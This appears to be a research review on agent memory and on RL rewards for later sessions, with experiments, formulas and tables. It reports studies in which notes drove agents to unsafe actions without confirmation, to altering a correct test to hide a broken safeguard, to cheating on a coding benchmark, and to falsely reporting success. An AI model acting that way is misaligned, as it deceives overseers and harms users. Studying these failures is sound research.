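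In one episode, a correct lesson from an early task contributed to a worse result on a later one. Opus 5 began a stream by launching a large cross-validation run before it had saved a usable model, and it ran out of time with nothing to submit. It identified the mistake and wrote itself a rule to save a valid solution in roughly the first three minutes, before any tuning. It never missed a submission again. On a later task, though, it trained a modest model on part of the data and made only two valid attempts. The agent that had been reset made eight, combined eleven neural networks and scored 0.998 against Opus 5's 0.978. Other programs were using the same machine, so memory can't account for all of the slow progress, but the change in approach is clear from the logs.

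### When saved experience does harm

Someone counting notes would have given Opus 5 credit for that rule. Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Trap*, studied such cases systematically. They gave models small coding chores, such as deleting an outdated to-do file, along with a tool for saving notes. When the model asked for confirmation, the user told it to stop asking. Five Claude models produced 599 notes in 600 of these sessions, so they were certainly not reluctant to write. (A user's stated preference is an obvious thing to save, more so than the fact that a test suite needs a local database.)

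A model used as a judge rated 93% of the notes as broader than what the user had asked for. A typical note turned a remark made during a clean-up into a standing rule never to ask for confirmation. In later sessions, the harness loaded the note automatically and the agent faced a high-stakes task, such as a large, suspicious payment. Without memory, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 took the unsafe action less than 1% of the time. With their own notes, Sonnet took it 66% to 81% of the time and Opus 35% to 58%, depending on the set of tasks. Giving them the raw transcript of the earlier session usually did less harm than giving them the note.

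Another experiment concerned tests, which are often worth leaving for later sessions. Agents first went through ten sessions in which the right repair was to update an outdated test, and many of their notes recorded a procedure like "when a test disagrees, update the test". They were then given a correct test that had caught a broken safeguard in code they couldn't change. Sonnet 5 hid the defect by altering the test in 82% of runs when it had its notes, 3% when it had no memory, and under 1% when it had transcripts.

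Liang and colleagues chose later tasks that the notes wouldn't apply to, so these rates don't measure how often notes do harm in everyday use. They also found that how broad a note looked didn't reliably predict how much unsafe behaviour it caused, so reading the notes and marking them for quality is not enough.

A note can also be accurate when written and become wrong later. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) had six models do a task with a small calendar, to-do or mail service, and then a second task of the same kind. In some runs, the service changed between the two tasks without notice. One change renamed the field for an event's participants from "attendees" to "guests". The service still accepted the old field but silently ignored it. Although the definition given to the agents listed the new name, agents with experience often used the old one, stored an event with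 no participants, and told the user that everything had worked.

When the documentation left out what a value meant, agents without experience succeeded 63% of the time. Valid experience raised this to 100%, and outdated experience lowered it to 23%, because experienced agents stopped checking, with at most 6% looking at the documentation before acting. With full documentation, more experience lowered success after a change, from 46% with one earlier task to 33% with three and 26% with ten. Experience stored in memory files also reduced success, though less than experience kept as conversations, and most of the files recorded the outdated field or value.

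These figures allow a rough estimate of when experience is worth keeping. Suppose the service has changed with probability $p$ by the time the agent needs it again. With the incomplete documentation, experience changes the chance of success by

$$0.37(1-p) - 0.40p,$$

which is positive as long as $p$ is below about 48%. With complete documentation, agents without experience already succeeded in 88% to 100% of tasks, so experience could add at most 12 points, and after a change it cost at least 39. It then pays only if $p$ is below about 24%, and possibly well below. (This ignores the effort that experience saves.) Foresight about notes therefore includes a judgement about how stable the world is, and an agent that declines to record a detail which is easy to look up and likely to change may be showing more of it than one that records everything. A better measure than the number of notes is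 how much they change success over a realistic mix of later tasks.

### Tasks that depend on earlier ones

An agent can solve each GAIA2 task or GitHub issue independently of the others, so remembering earlier ones is helpful but not necessary. *MemoryArena* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains tasks that require memory. In the travel-planning tasks, the agent plans a trip for one person, and then others join one by one with requests such as having dinner with Rebecca on the second day. Each request comes in a separate session. In the other tasks, the agent shops for compatible products, searches with a growing list of conditions, and works through proofs in mathematics and physics that build on earlier results.

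Released models score low on these series of tasks. In the original tests, no system completed any group trip, and the best average across all domains was 20%, from a small GPT-5 model that could search its past sessions. More recently, Froger and colleagues report that Muse Glimmer 30B, before their training experiment, solved 35.0% of the physics tasks, 4.0% of the shopping tasks, 2.0% of the mathematics tasks and 0.1% of the trips. In *Harness the Memory* (2026), the much smaller Qwen3-8B earned between 2.6% and 4.0% partial credit on travel planning, whatever kind of memory it had. *MemoryLake on MemoryArena* (2026) cautions against comparing scores across papers, because models and test procedures differ. None of these scores comes from the strongest models of late 2026.

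Low scores on MemoryArena are also poor evidence of neglect. The benchmark updates the memory after every session, so information is saved whether or not the agent thinks ahead. The agent may fail because the memory system stored the wrong things, because the agent made poor use of what the memory returned, or because the planning was too hard.

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, measure improvement more directly. Their tasks share a hidden structure that an agent can learn only by working on them. In one, it answers 40 questions about a database with deliberately obscure table names and earns more reward the fewer queries it uses. Halfway through, the tables change, and some of what it has learned becomes wrong. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the agent achieves,

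$$\hat g = \frac{\bar r_{\text{persistent}} - \bar r_{\text{fresh}}}{r_{\max} - \bar r_{\text{fresh}}},$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward and $r_{\max}$ the highest possible. An agent that averages 0.40 in fresh sessions and 0.55 with experience, out of a possible 1, scores 25%. That is close to the best result in the paper, 25.4%, which Sonnet 4.6 achieved over six domains with its full history in the context window. The same system leads the public leaderboard of Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, with a slightly lower gain of 24.1%. Even this system improved hardly at all on the software-engineering tasks.

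In some runs, a notepad that the model updated at every step replaced its full history. With the notepad, Sonnet 4.6's gain fell from 25.4% to 18.2%, and GPT-5.4's from 20.1% to 7.8%. Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly better with it, though the difference was within the margin of error. The harness required the notes, so unwillingness to write them can't explain the losses. Either the models chose badly what to record, or a notepad was poorly suited to storing what they had learned.

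### Why comparing released models can't isolate the reward

DeepSeek and GPT-5.4 differ in training data, size and architecture as well as reward, so DeepSeek's larger losses don't show that its developers rewarded it more narrowly than OpenAI rewarded GPT-5.4. Froger and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek may also have lost more because it was trained differently on summarised histories, or because its attention mechanism makes it worse at finding things in a long context. On a test of such retrieval with a million tokens, DeepSeek scored 83.5 and Opus 4.6 scored 92.9.

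Comparing models from the same company doesn't isolate the cause of a difference in behavior either. In *The Memory Trap*, notes from legitimate test repairs raised Opus 4.8's rate of cheating on a coding benchmark from 29% to 74%, but raised Fable 5's only from 18% to 19%. Presumably this is due to a difference in how Anthropic built the two models, but it could be almost any difference. The harness also varied in the research tasks, where Qin and colleagues ran the Claude models in Claude Code, the GPT models in Codex and Kimi in OpenCode.

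These studies also don't establish how common the neglect is, because none of them measured how often an agent about to lose its conversation leaves an unrequested note that would be worth the effort. Agents did save plenty when they had a notes tool and a clear preference to record, and they built scripts that were immediately useful. Testing the reward's influence requires runs from a shared starting checkpoint. Froger and colleagues later compared such runs with Muse Glimmer 30B.

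## One model trained with and without resets

Froger and colleagues trained Muse Glimmer 30B in several ways, each time from the same checkpoint and on the same 9,600 tasks. Size, architecture, pretraining and earlier post-training therefore can't explain why one run did better than another. The runs differed in the history before each task, the number of tasks in a session, the reward, and the computing time each set-up needed, so the explanation must be among these differences, unless it was chance.

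### The training runs

Human annotators wrote and checked 27,000 tasks in the style of GAIA2, the assistant benchmark, on simulated phones that don't appear in the test. The researchers arranged these tasks into 1,600 sequences and trained on six tasks from each, using earlier ones to build up a history. They had the starting checkpoint work through a sequence until its conversation exceeded roughly 100,000 tokens, then saved the conversation, the files and the state of the phone. The agent in training continued from this fixed history, and the training updates applied only to what it wrote afterwards. The checkpoint had succeeded at about a quarter of the tasks in these histories, so they contained many mistakes.

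The runs were:

- Single-task RL: one task in a fresh session, with reward for that task alone.
- Single-task RL with a history: one task after a frozen history, again with reward for that task alone.
- Sequences without a history: six tasks in a row in a session that starts empty. The reward for each task includes downstream credit, the part that comes from the outcomes of later tasks.
- Seq-RL (short for sequential RL): six tasks in a row after a frozen history, with downstream credit.
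- Seq-RL without downstream credit: the same, but with reward for each task's own outcome only.

The score for a single task is mostly success or failure, with some partial credit:

$$r_i = 0.85\,y_i + 0.15\,F_2.$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 if the agent solves task $i$ and 0 otherwise. $F_2$ measures how well the agent's changes to the phone match a reference solution, and penalises missing changes more than harmful extra ones. An agent that fails a task but makes three of the four required changes and no harmful ones has an $F_2$ of 0.79, so it earns about 0.12.

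Downstream credit then mixes in the average score on the later tasks of the same six:

$$R_i = 0.85\,r_i + 0.15 \cdot \frac{1}{6-i}\sum_{j=i+1}^{6} r_j \quad (i<6), \qquad R_6 = r_6.$$

An agent that solves the first task gets a reward between 0.85 and 1 for it, depending on how well it does on the next five. If it fails the first task completely, it gets at most 0.15. Everything the agent writes during a task, including any summary of the history, receives that task's reward.

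### Results

Froger and colleagues tested the trained models on GAIA2 and on SWE-Bench Pro, the benchmark of GitHub issues. The training contained no software tasks, so SWE-Bench Pro tests whether the effects carry over to a new kind of work. Average success, in percent, was:

| Training | GAIA2 Search, fresh → persistent | GAIA2 Execution, fresh → persistent | SWE-Bench Pro, fresh → persistent |
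|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting checkpoint) | 91.4 → 87.9 | 86.1 → 84.4 | 45.8 → 25.6 |
| Single-task RL | 92.1 → 87.9 | 88.6 → 82.1 | 46.3 → 24.4 |
| Single-task RL with a history | 92.8 → 92.1 | 86.3 → 85.1 | 47.6 → 41.3 |
| Sequences without a history | 92.8 → 90.1 | 88.2 → 85.1 | 47.6 → 36.9 |
| Seq-RL | 92.8 → 92.5 | 87.2 → 86.3 | 48.0 → 42.0 |
| Seq-RL without downstream credit | persistent only: 90.1 | persistent only: 84.6 | persistent only: 39.1 |

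The large effects were on SWE-Bench Pro, where the starting checkpoint's solve rate was 20.2 points lower in persistent sessions than in fresh ones. That loss was far bigger than any of the three released models had with the same context window. Seq-RL cut the loss to 6.0 points and did better than the starting checkpoint in all 11 repositories.

The agents' behaviour helps to explain the difference. In persistent sessions, the starting checkpoint spent 1.1 turns per issue on testing, compared with 3.8 in fresh sessions, and it increasingly submitted empty patches. After Seq-RL, testing in persistent sessions rose to 2.7 turns per issue. These turns checked the current fix, and a test left in the repository couldn't have helped with the next issue because the harness replaces the code each time. The improvement on SWE-Bench Pro therefore comes mostly from working carefully after a long history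 rather than from preparing for later work.

### What single-task RL changed

On GAIA2 Execution, success in fresh sessions rose from 86.1% (95% interval 81.3 to 90.9) to 88.6% (84.0 to 93.2) after single-task RL, while success in persistent sessions fell from 84.4% (80.1 to 88.7) to 82.1% (77.5 to 86.7). The sequential gap, persistent minus fresh, went from −1.7 ± 3.8 to −6.5 ± 5.9 percentage points. A short-horizon bias could produce this pattern, but so could chance, since the intervals before and after training overlap on all three measures.

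The contrast looks sharper if we count only the tasks that the agent solved in all five attempts. Out of 95 Execution tasks, that number rose after training from 63 to 71 in fresh sessions and fell from 57 to 55 in persistent ones. The agent became more reliable in fresh sessions, where it had trained, but the gain didn't carry over to persistent ones. The loss of two tasks is no evidence that training made the agent worse.

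Single-task RL also shortened the agent's output, although this training had no length penalty. On Search tasks, output fell from 8,460 to 5,250 tokens in fresh sessions and from 3,960 to 2,560 in persistent ones. But the agent used Python more often. In persistent sessions, the share of tasks in which it used Python rose from 67.0% to 83.9% on Search and from 23.4% to 47.2% on Execution. Python use also rose in fresh sessions, though by less. This is the opposite of what one might expect if short-horizon bias had taught the agent to stop preparing for later tasks. Python use is a poor measure of foresight, since scripts help with the current task too, but it's the closest one in the experiment.

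The run was also a weak treatment, with average reward in single-task RL rising only from 0.537 to 0.555 over three passes through the data, because the starting checkpoint had already had so much similar training. *Muse Glimmer 30B* describes synthetic training data built on the same design as GAIA2, with invented users, each with a network of contacts and weeks of messages and appointments. Some of those tasks simulated several days of use and included memory tools for the model. Any bias from that earlier training would be present in every row of the table.

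### Practice with long histories explains most of the recovery

Single-task RL with a history is the most informative run for the question of reward. Its reward covered one task and no later ones, as in ordinary single-task RL, but its success rate in persistent sessions differed from Seq-RL's by only 0.4 to 1.2 points on all three test sets. On SWE-Bench Pro, it succeeded 41.3% of the time, compared with 24.4% for ordinary single-task RL.

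A reward that ignores later tasks therefore can't be the main obstacle to good performance in persistent sessions, at least for this model. The agent needed practice at working after a long history that included mistakes. A small sequential gap also doesn't show that an agent makes later tasks easier, because the agent may just cope well with what earlier tasks left behind.

A gap of this kind can arise without any reward. In *Evaluating Agents Across Runtime Contracts*, May, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a small model, Qwen3-8B, to imitate recorded solutions to a packing puzzle. The agent writes short blocks of Python to inspect items with hidden properties and choose the most valuable set under a weight limit. One copy learned from recordings in which variables persisted between blocks, and the other from recordings in which they disappeared after each block. The researchers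 then tested both copies under both conditions.

With a generous limit on tool calls, the copy trained on disappearing variables reached 0.51 of the best possible value in its own setting and only 0.23 when variables persisted, although persistence gives an agent more to work with. The copy trained on persistent variables scored 0.77 in its own setting and 0.61 in the other. May and colleagues summarise such a pattern by asking how much more one copy gains from persistence than the other:

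$$D = (Q_{PP} - Q_{PS}) - (Q_{SP} - Q_{SS}),$$

where the first letter gives the setting in training, the second gives the setting in the test, and $P$ and $S$ stand for persistent and stateless. Here $D$ is $0.16 - (-0.28) = 0.44$. The recordings with disappearing variables were about 2.3 times as long, so the copies differ in more than their assumptions about memory. Still, neither had ever received a reward for anything.

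*State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026) found an even larger performance gap. Three small models trained on a compact display of their work completed all 50 test workflows with that display and none with the full display, which contained more information.

The same subtraction works for Muse Glimmer. On SWE-Bench Pro, the gap was 15.9 points smaller after Seq-RL than after single-task RL, and adding only the frozen history to single-task RL accounts for 15.6 of those points. The corresponding figures are 4.0 and 3.6 on Search, and 5.6 and 5.3 on Execution. Adding the frozen history therefore achieved almost all of the reduction in the gap without changing the reward horizon.

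Training on sequences without a frozen history also raised persistent-session success on SWE-Bench Pro, by 12.5 points over single-task RL. The frozen history raised it by 16.9 points and the two together by 17.6, far less than the sum of 29.4. Presumably the model learns much the same thing from both, since six tasks in a row build up a history of their own. But the run with sequences and no frozen history also used downstream credit. No run used sequences without either of these, so we can't tell how much of the 12.5 points came from the sequences themselves.

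The clear benefit of Seq-RL was that it used 21% to 41% fewer output tokens than single-task RL with a history, at similar or slightly better accuracy. This could come from downstream credit or just from practice at doing several tasks in one session. The detailed behavioural comparisons don't show which, because they cover only the starting checkpoint, single-task RL and Seq-RL.

The experiment also doesn't show what went wrong in the long sessions. Froger and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't separate the effects of outdated beliefs, lossy summaries, earlier damage to the phone's data and reduced effort. All of these can occur in the same session and make one another worse. A frozen history gives the agent practice dealing with all of them at once.

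### Tasks that require memory

Froger and colleagues also tested three of the checkpoints on MemoryArena, where later sessions depend on the results of earlier ones. In the physics tasks, the starting checkpoint succeeded 35.0% of the time, the single-task RL checkpoint 25.0%, and the Seq-RL checkpoint 55.0%. On travel planning, where complete success is very rare, Seq-RL raised partial progress from 3.1 to 10.3 out of 100. It also improved progress in the other two kinds of task.

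The 10-point drop in physics is much larger than single-task RL's biggest loss on the three main test sets, which was 2.3 points on Execution in persistent sessions. But the harness gave the agent the joined records of earlier sessions, so the drop reflects how well the agent used earlier work, not how well it chose what to save. The test also left out single-task RL with a history, which might have done as well as Seq-RL here, as it nearly did elsewhere. Poorer search through long text probably didn't cause the drop, because both RL runs improved on the starting checkpoint in a separate test of finding passages in long documents, with overlapping intervals.

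### How strong is the evidence for downstream credit?

Seq-RL with and without downstream credit is the only pair of runs that differs in the reward alone. Both runs used the same histories and sequences, and each took about 25,000 GPU-hours. The other runs took between 15,000 and 22,000, so the comparisons between them also involve unequal computing time. Removing the credit lowered persistent-session success from 92.5% to 90.1% on Search, from 86.3% to 84.6% on Execution and from 42.0% to 39.1% on SWE-Bench Pro. The intervals overlap in all three cases, and Froger and colleagues call the evidence limited.

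Overlapping intervals don't rule out a real difference. The two models attempted the same tasks, so their results can be compared task by task. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) explains that this kind of comparison has a smaller standard error when both models tend to succeed on the same tasks. The comparison would have to treat each sequence as a unit, because tasks within it affect one another. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) warns that ignoring this kind of grouping makes results look more certain than they are.

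Even a perfect analysis of the tasks would not account for randomness in training. RL learns from randomly sampled attempts, so repeating a run produces a somewhat different model. Froger and colleagues report no repeat runs. The three results in favour of downstream credit all come from the same two trained models, so they are not independent confirmations.

Estimates of this luck vary widely. In *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026), three nearly identical RL runs of an 8-billion-parameter agent differed by 1.6 points on one group of benchmarks and 2.0 on another, about the size of the effect in question. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) found steadier results when it trained a 32-billion-parameter model on coding problems, with a standard deviation below 0.5 points across three runs. *Why2Speak* (2026) compared two rewards with three runs each. Its results varied more between runs with the same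 reward than between the two rewards, and one effect changed sign from run to run.

Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, gives a standard formula for the number of runs that each condition needs:

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \cdot 2\sigma^2}{\Delta^2},$$

where $\Delta$ is the true difference and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between repeat runs. This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If $\sigma$ is 1 point, the 2.9-point difference on SWE-Bench Pro needs about two runs per condition and the 1.7-point difference on Execution needs about six. With the 5 points that Verma measured in small-budget experiments, the numbers are 47 and 136. Six runs of each kind would cost around 300,000 GPU-hours, which goes some way to explaining why nobody has done it.

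If the difference is real, downstream credit might have helped by keeping the agent exploring rather than by teaching it to prepare for later tasks. Without downstream credit, reward levelled off sooner and the agent's choices became less varied after about two passes through the data. With it, reward kept rising and the choices became more varied late in training. Splitting the scores by task position could test this explanation, because better exploration should help the first of the six tasks as much as any other, while preparation can't help it.

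### Whether Seq-RL would reward the note

In the running example, a careful note lowers the chance of success in the current session by 2 points and raises it by 10 points in each of five later sessions. Treat each session as one of the six training tasks, and suppose that the agent writes the note during the first. Ignoring partial credit, the Seq-RL reward values it at

$$0.85 \times (-0.02) + 0.15 \times 0.10 = -0.017 + 0.015 = -0.002.$$

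The note is still not worth writing, although it adds nearly half a solved task over the six sessions. In general, if an action costs $c$ now and raises later success by $g$ on average, it pays only when

$$0.15\,g > 0.85\,c, \quad\text{that is,}\quad g > 5.7\,c.$$

The note's average benefit is only five times its cost. If the reward were the plain sum over six sessions, an average benefit of just over a fifth of the cost would be enough.

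The averaging causes much of this difference. It keeps rewards on the same scale at every position, but a note that helps five later tasks earns no more reward than one that gives the same help to a single later task. The example note would break even if the weight on later tasks rose from 0.15 to just above one sixth, so whether its net effect on reward is positive or negative depends on a fairly arbitrary setting.

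The baseline calculation makes matters worse. The trainer subtracts one average from the rewards of all eight attempts and six positions, so a note that improves later tasks also raises the average subtracted from the reward for the task where the agent wrote it. If every task takes the same number of tokens, the note is effectively worth about −0.012 with downstream credit and −0.030 without it. The two runs still differ by about 0.018, but both discourage writing the note.

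That difference is small compared with the other influences on reward. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives an equation for how quickly RL changes the frequency of a behaviour, based on how many standard deviations the behaviour's reward lies above that of the alternatives. Rewards that are mostly 0 or 1 have a standard deviation of up to about 0.5, so 0.018 is roughly 0.04 standard deviations. Using measurements made before RL began, the equation correctly predicted whether particular misbehaviours would become more or less common under different rewards. Researchers could make a similar forecast for notes before paying for a full run, by comparing the rewards of attempts with and without them.

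The training tasks also gave the agent little to prepare for. The annotators had specified each task independently, and the conversation and files carried over, so a note would mostly have repeated what the agent could still see. Downstream credit could reward a reusable script, an undamaged calendar or a good summary of the history, but there were few chances to reward a note written for a reader starting from an empty conversation. The small effect of removing downstream credit is therefore weak evidence about how agents would respond to a reward that gave later sessions more weight, on tasks where one session's work decides whether the next succeeds.

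## Rewards that reach into later sessions

Researchers can train two copies of one checkpoint on the same tasks, with the same memory and amount of practice, but reward one for the current session only and the other for later sessions too. If only the second copy leaves useful notes, the first copy's short-term reward was part of the reason it didn't. When Froger and colleagues ran a comparison like this, rewarding later sessions added only 1.7 to 2.9 points, but their tasks gave the agent little to prepare for. Other researchers have built tasks where preparation matters much more, though most of them also changed something besides the reward.

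### Reward summed over several attempts

The idea is older than language-model agents. In meta-reinforcement learning, an agent trains in many environments so that it learns how to learn about a new one. Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, did this with a recurrent network, a small model that carries an internal state from step to step. The network made several attempts at the same maze and kept its internal state between them, but lost it when the maze changed. Its reward was the discounted total over all the attempts. (The whole series is therefore one episode in the sense of the stretch over which reward adds up, although Duan and colleagues use the word for a single attempt.)

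The internal state works like a notes file. Each step in the maze reduced the reward by 0.04 and reaching the target added 1, so looking down a side passage lowered the reward for the current attempt but could save steps on the next one. The best strategy was to search efficiently on the first attempt and then go straight to the target.

A reward that covers every attempt doesn't guarantee that training will produce such a strategy. Duan and colleagues also had the network choose repeatedly among slot machines with unknown odds. In the hardest version, with 50 machines and 500 pulls, it won 439 times on average, while a strategy from the mathematical literature won 464 times. When they trained the same network to imitate that strategy, it did as well as the strategy itself. The network could therefore carry out the better strategy, and the reward favoured it, but RL hadn't produced it.

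*First-Explore, then Exploit* (2023) describes one way summed reward can lead to greedy behaviour. Exploring increases reward only if the agent can use what it finds, and early in training it can't. If the first machine is better than average, trying the others loses reward, so the agent learns to avoid them. It then never collects the information it needs to learn to exploit.

The same problem applies to the note in the running example, which lowers reward by 0.02 now and adds 0.10 in each of five later sessions. If those sessions get only a fraction $u$ of the benefit, the note changes total reward by $-0.02 + 0.50u$, which is negative when $u$ is below 4%. Even a small fraction is enough to make up for the initial loss, but an agent that never opens the notes file gets no benefit at all.

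Stadie, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Some Considerations on Learning to Explore via Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, saw greedy behaviour when they ran RL² in Krazy World, a grid where the colours and effects of the squares change from one world to the next. The agent would find one goal square and then refuse to explore further. Their variant, E-RL², designates some attempts as exploratory and ignores the reward from them when it updates the network:

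$$R_i = \sum_{j \ge i} \gamma^j r_j\, \chi_j,$$

where $\chi_j$ is 0 during an exploratory attempt and 1 otherwise. With one attempt of each kind, only the final attempt counts. E-RL² had the best final score of the methods tested in Krazy World, where RL² did poorly. It also solved many of the mazes in a second test, while RL² solved them only sporadically.

RL² already included reward from the last attempt, and E-RL² removed the earlier rewards that competed with it. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that this makes reward sparser, and that it may help when the pursuit of frequent, immediate reward prevents exploration. The method would suit a coding agent poorly, because the agent would get no reward for fixing the first bug. Discounting rewards from later sessions keeps the reward for the current one and lets the trainer choose how much the later ones count.

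### A discount across attempts

*Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to a language model, Qwen3-4B. Its method, LaMer, gives the model up to three attempts at the same task, stopping when one succeeds. After a failure, the model writes a reflection on what went wrong, and the next attempt starts with that reflection and the record of the failed attempt in its context.

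LaMer has two discount factors. An action at step $t$ of attempt $n$ earns the return

$$G = \left(r_t + \gamma_{\text{step}}\, r_{t+1} + \gamma_{\text{step}}^2\, r_{t+2} + \dots\right) + \left(\gamma_{\text{traj}}\, g_{n+1} + \gamma_{\text{traj}}^2\, g_{n+2} + \dots\right).$$

The first bracket is the reward still to come in the current attempt, discounted by $\gamma_{\text{step}}$ per step. The second adds the rewards of later attempts, $g_{n+1}$, $g_{n+2}$ and so on, discounted by $\gamma_{\text{traj}}$ per attempt. If $\gamma_{\text{traj}}$ is 0, the second bracket disappears and an action earns credit only for reward from its own attempt.

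If the same factor applies between sessions, the running example's note is worth

$$-0.02 + 0.10\,(\gamma + \gamma^2 + \gamma^3 + \gamma^4 + \gamma^5).$$

At $\gamma = 1/6$ the bracket is 0.2, so the note breaks even at a discount of about one sixth. In general, a note that lowers reward by $c$ in the current session and raises it by $g$ in each of many later sessions breaks even at $c/(c+g)$. The example note's value would be +0.118 at LaMer's default discount of 0.6 and +0.349 at 0.9.

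Jiang and colleagues found that the best value of $\gamma_{\text{traj}}$ depended on the task. It was around 0.6 for Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and Webshop, a simulated online shop, but about 0.9 for MineSweeper, where the player deduces what lies under hidden cells. A higher value therefore isn't always better, perhaps because it also makes the reward for earlier attempts depend more on luck in later ones.

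The table compares LaMer with GiGPO, the strongest method that rewarded each attempt separately. Both trained on the same number of attempts. The figures are the percentage of tasks solved within one, two and three attempts:

| Task | GiGPO | LaMer |
|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 41.6 / 43.6 / 44.1 | 42.4 / 52.0 / 55.9 |
| MineSweeper | 52.0 / 54.9 / 55.1 | 44.1 / 66.4 / 74.4 |
| Webshop | 73.4 / 74.6 / 75.2 | 67.8 / 84.4 / 89.1 |

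LaMer's first attempts succeeded less often than GiGPO's, by 7.9 points in MineSweeper and 5.6 in Webshop, as one would expect of an agent that gives up some success now for information it can use later. Whether that is a good trade depends on the discount. If a success is worth 1, multiplied by $\gamma$ for each failed attempt before it, LaMer's results in MineSweeper are worth $0.441 + 0.223\gamma + 0.080\gamma^2$ and GiGPO's are worth $0.520 + 0.029\gamma + 0.002\gamma^2$. The two are equal when $\gamma$ is about 0.36, or about 0.33 in Webshop. Below these values, training would favour GiGPO's behaviour, even though it solves far fewer tasks in three attempts.

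These results don't isolate the effect of the reward, because the GiGPO agent never practised with reflections or records of failed attempts. Froger and colleagues found that practice with a history accounted for most of their improvement, and it may have helped LaMer too. Varying $\gamma_{\text{traj}}$ keeps the practice the same, but the comparison that matters for short-horizon bias is between zero and a positive value. LaMer's attempts also all concern the same task, so a reflection is like a note for someone about to retry the same bug fix, which is easier to write than a note for next week's work.

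### Connect the Dots

*Connect the Dots* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses a series of different tasks in the same environment. After each task, the agent rewrites a short text called a hint, using the old hint and the record of the task. The harness adds the new hint to the prompt for the next task, and nothing else carries over. Training covers both solving the tasks and rewriting the hint.

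For solving task $j$ in a series of $S$ tasks, numbered from 0, the return is the mean reward of that task and all later ones:

$$R_j = \frac{1}{S-j}\sum_{\ell=j}^{S-1} r_\ell.$$

In a series of four tasks, the agent receives the average of all four rewards for its work on the first task, but only the final task's reward for its work on that task. For writing a hint, it receives a small reward for correct format, averaged with the rewards of the remaining tasks.

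This gives later tasks much more weight than Seq-RL does. Over six sessions, the running example's note would be worth $(-0.02 + 0.50)/6 = +0.08$, compared with −0.002 under Seq-RL. For its baseline, the trainer compares work only with work at the same position in other runs of the same series, whereas Seq-RL pools all positions. In early experiments, Chen and colleagues gave every action the total reward for the series, but couldn't train the agent effectively that way. Under that scheme, an action in the fourth task gets credit or blame for the first task, which it could not have affected.

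The environments have hidden rules, so the agent has to carry information forward. In FrozenLake-Obscure, the agent has to cross a small grid to a goal without falling into a hole. It has four buttons, one for each direction, but doesn't know which is which. The button assignment stays the same throughout a series of tasks and changes for the next series. If three of the four squares around the agent are holes, its first press fails 75% of the time, however skilled it is. A hint that records what each button does removes this risk from later tasks in the series.

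Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on series of four such tasks. Its success rate rose from 0.18 to 0.45 on the first task and from 0.28 to 0.76 on the fourth.

The first task is a control because no hint exists yet. Training can still improve the agent on it, for example by teaching it to plan a path or to work out the buttons as it goes, and those skills should help with the fourth task too. But the success rate rose by 0.48 on the fourth task and 0.27 on the first, so the advantage of coming fourth grew from 0.10 to 0.31. The different starting points don't explain this, because the odds of success also rose more on the fourth task (about 8.1-fold) than on the first (about 3.7-fold).

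The same check gave a different result in a simulated computer terminal, where the agent had not trained. Its scores improved, but it did no better on later tasks in a series than on early ones. Chen and colleagues think this is because the tasks were largely unrelated. Without the first task as a control, the improvement could have been mistaken for better use of hints.

The control is imperfect because the reward for the first task also counts success in the later ones, so the trained agent may give up some success in the first to find out what the buttons do. In that case, 0.45 understates its general skill, and part of the growth in the advantage is an artefact. It's also unclear from the figures whether the agent got better at gathering information, writing hints or using them.

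They also don't show that the agent became more willing to write. The harness makes the agent write a hint after each task, the prompt explains what a useful hint contains, and the task instructions mention that information found along the way may help later. An agent that has just fixed a bug and is deciding whether to spend three more steps on a note gets no such help.

The researchers also trained the larger Qwen3.6-27B on science and engineering problems. In one problem, the agent looks for low-cost routes across a grid and sees a square's cost only after passing near it. Before training, the model did worse on later tasks than on the first. Its own hint and the partly revealed map seem to have confused it. After training, it did better on later tasks. The model had its notes before training but couldn't use them well, so the longer reward corrected a capability limit.

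None of the experiments trained the same model with a reward for one task at a time. The appendices compare three training methods, but these differ only in how they compute the update from the same return.

### Rewards for reusable skills

*Reinforcement Learning for Self-Improving Agent with Skill Library* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) came closer to the missing comparison. It used AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps and groups tasks into scenarios of three with similar instructions. The agent writes Python functions as it works and saves those that run without error to a library. The underlying model was Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, first trained to imitate transcripts from Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

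In training, the agent did two tasks from the same scenario in a row, and the second task could use functions from the first. The researchers tried three rewards with this arrangement:

- Own outcome: each task earns reward for its own result.
- Chain bonus: both tasks earn an extra point if both succeed.
- Skill bonus: the first task earns an extra point if both succeed and the second uses a function from the first. The second task earns an extra point if it succeeds with such a function.

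The results on the standard test set were:

| Reward | Tasks solved (%) | Scenarios fully solved (%) | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own outcome | 69.8 | 55.4 | 13.1 |
| Chain bonus | 67.9 | 56.6 | 15.7 |
| Skill bonus | 72.0 | 60.7 | 12.1 |

The chain bonus is the purest test of reach, because it rewards success in a later task without specifying how to achieve it. It led to less reuse than the own-outcome reward, when it should have led to more if short reach were the main obstacle. Wang and colleagues suggest that early in training, most pairs of successes didn't involve any reuse, so the bonus reinforced working without the library.

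The running example shows how weak the incentive can be. Suppose tasks succeed 60% of the time, and a note lowers this to 58% in the first task and raises it to 70% in the second. With the chain bonus, the first task's expected reward is $0.58 + 0.58 \times 0.70 = 0.986$ with the note and $0.60 + 0.60 \times 0.60 = 0.960$ without it. The note adds only 0.026, which is small compared with the random variation in reward from two tasks that can each fail for many other reasons.

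The skill bonus did increase reuse, but it rewards reuse directly, so an agent could earn it by calling an old function where a new line of code would have worked as well. The differences in the table are also small. The skill bonus's lead over the own-outcome reward amounts to about three of the 56 test scenarios. Testing each model three times doesn't show how much the results would vary if the training were repeated. With the skill bonus, extending the series from two tasks to three brought no improvement.

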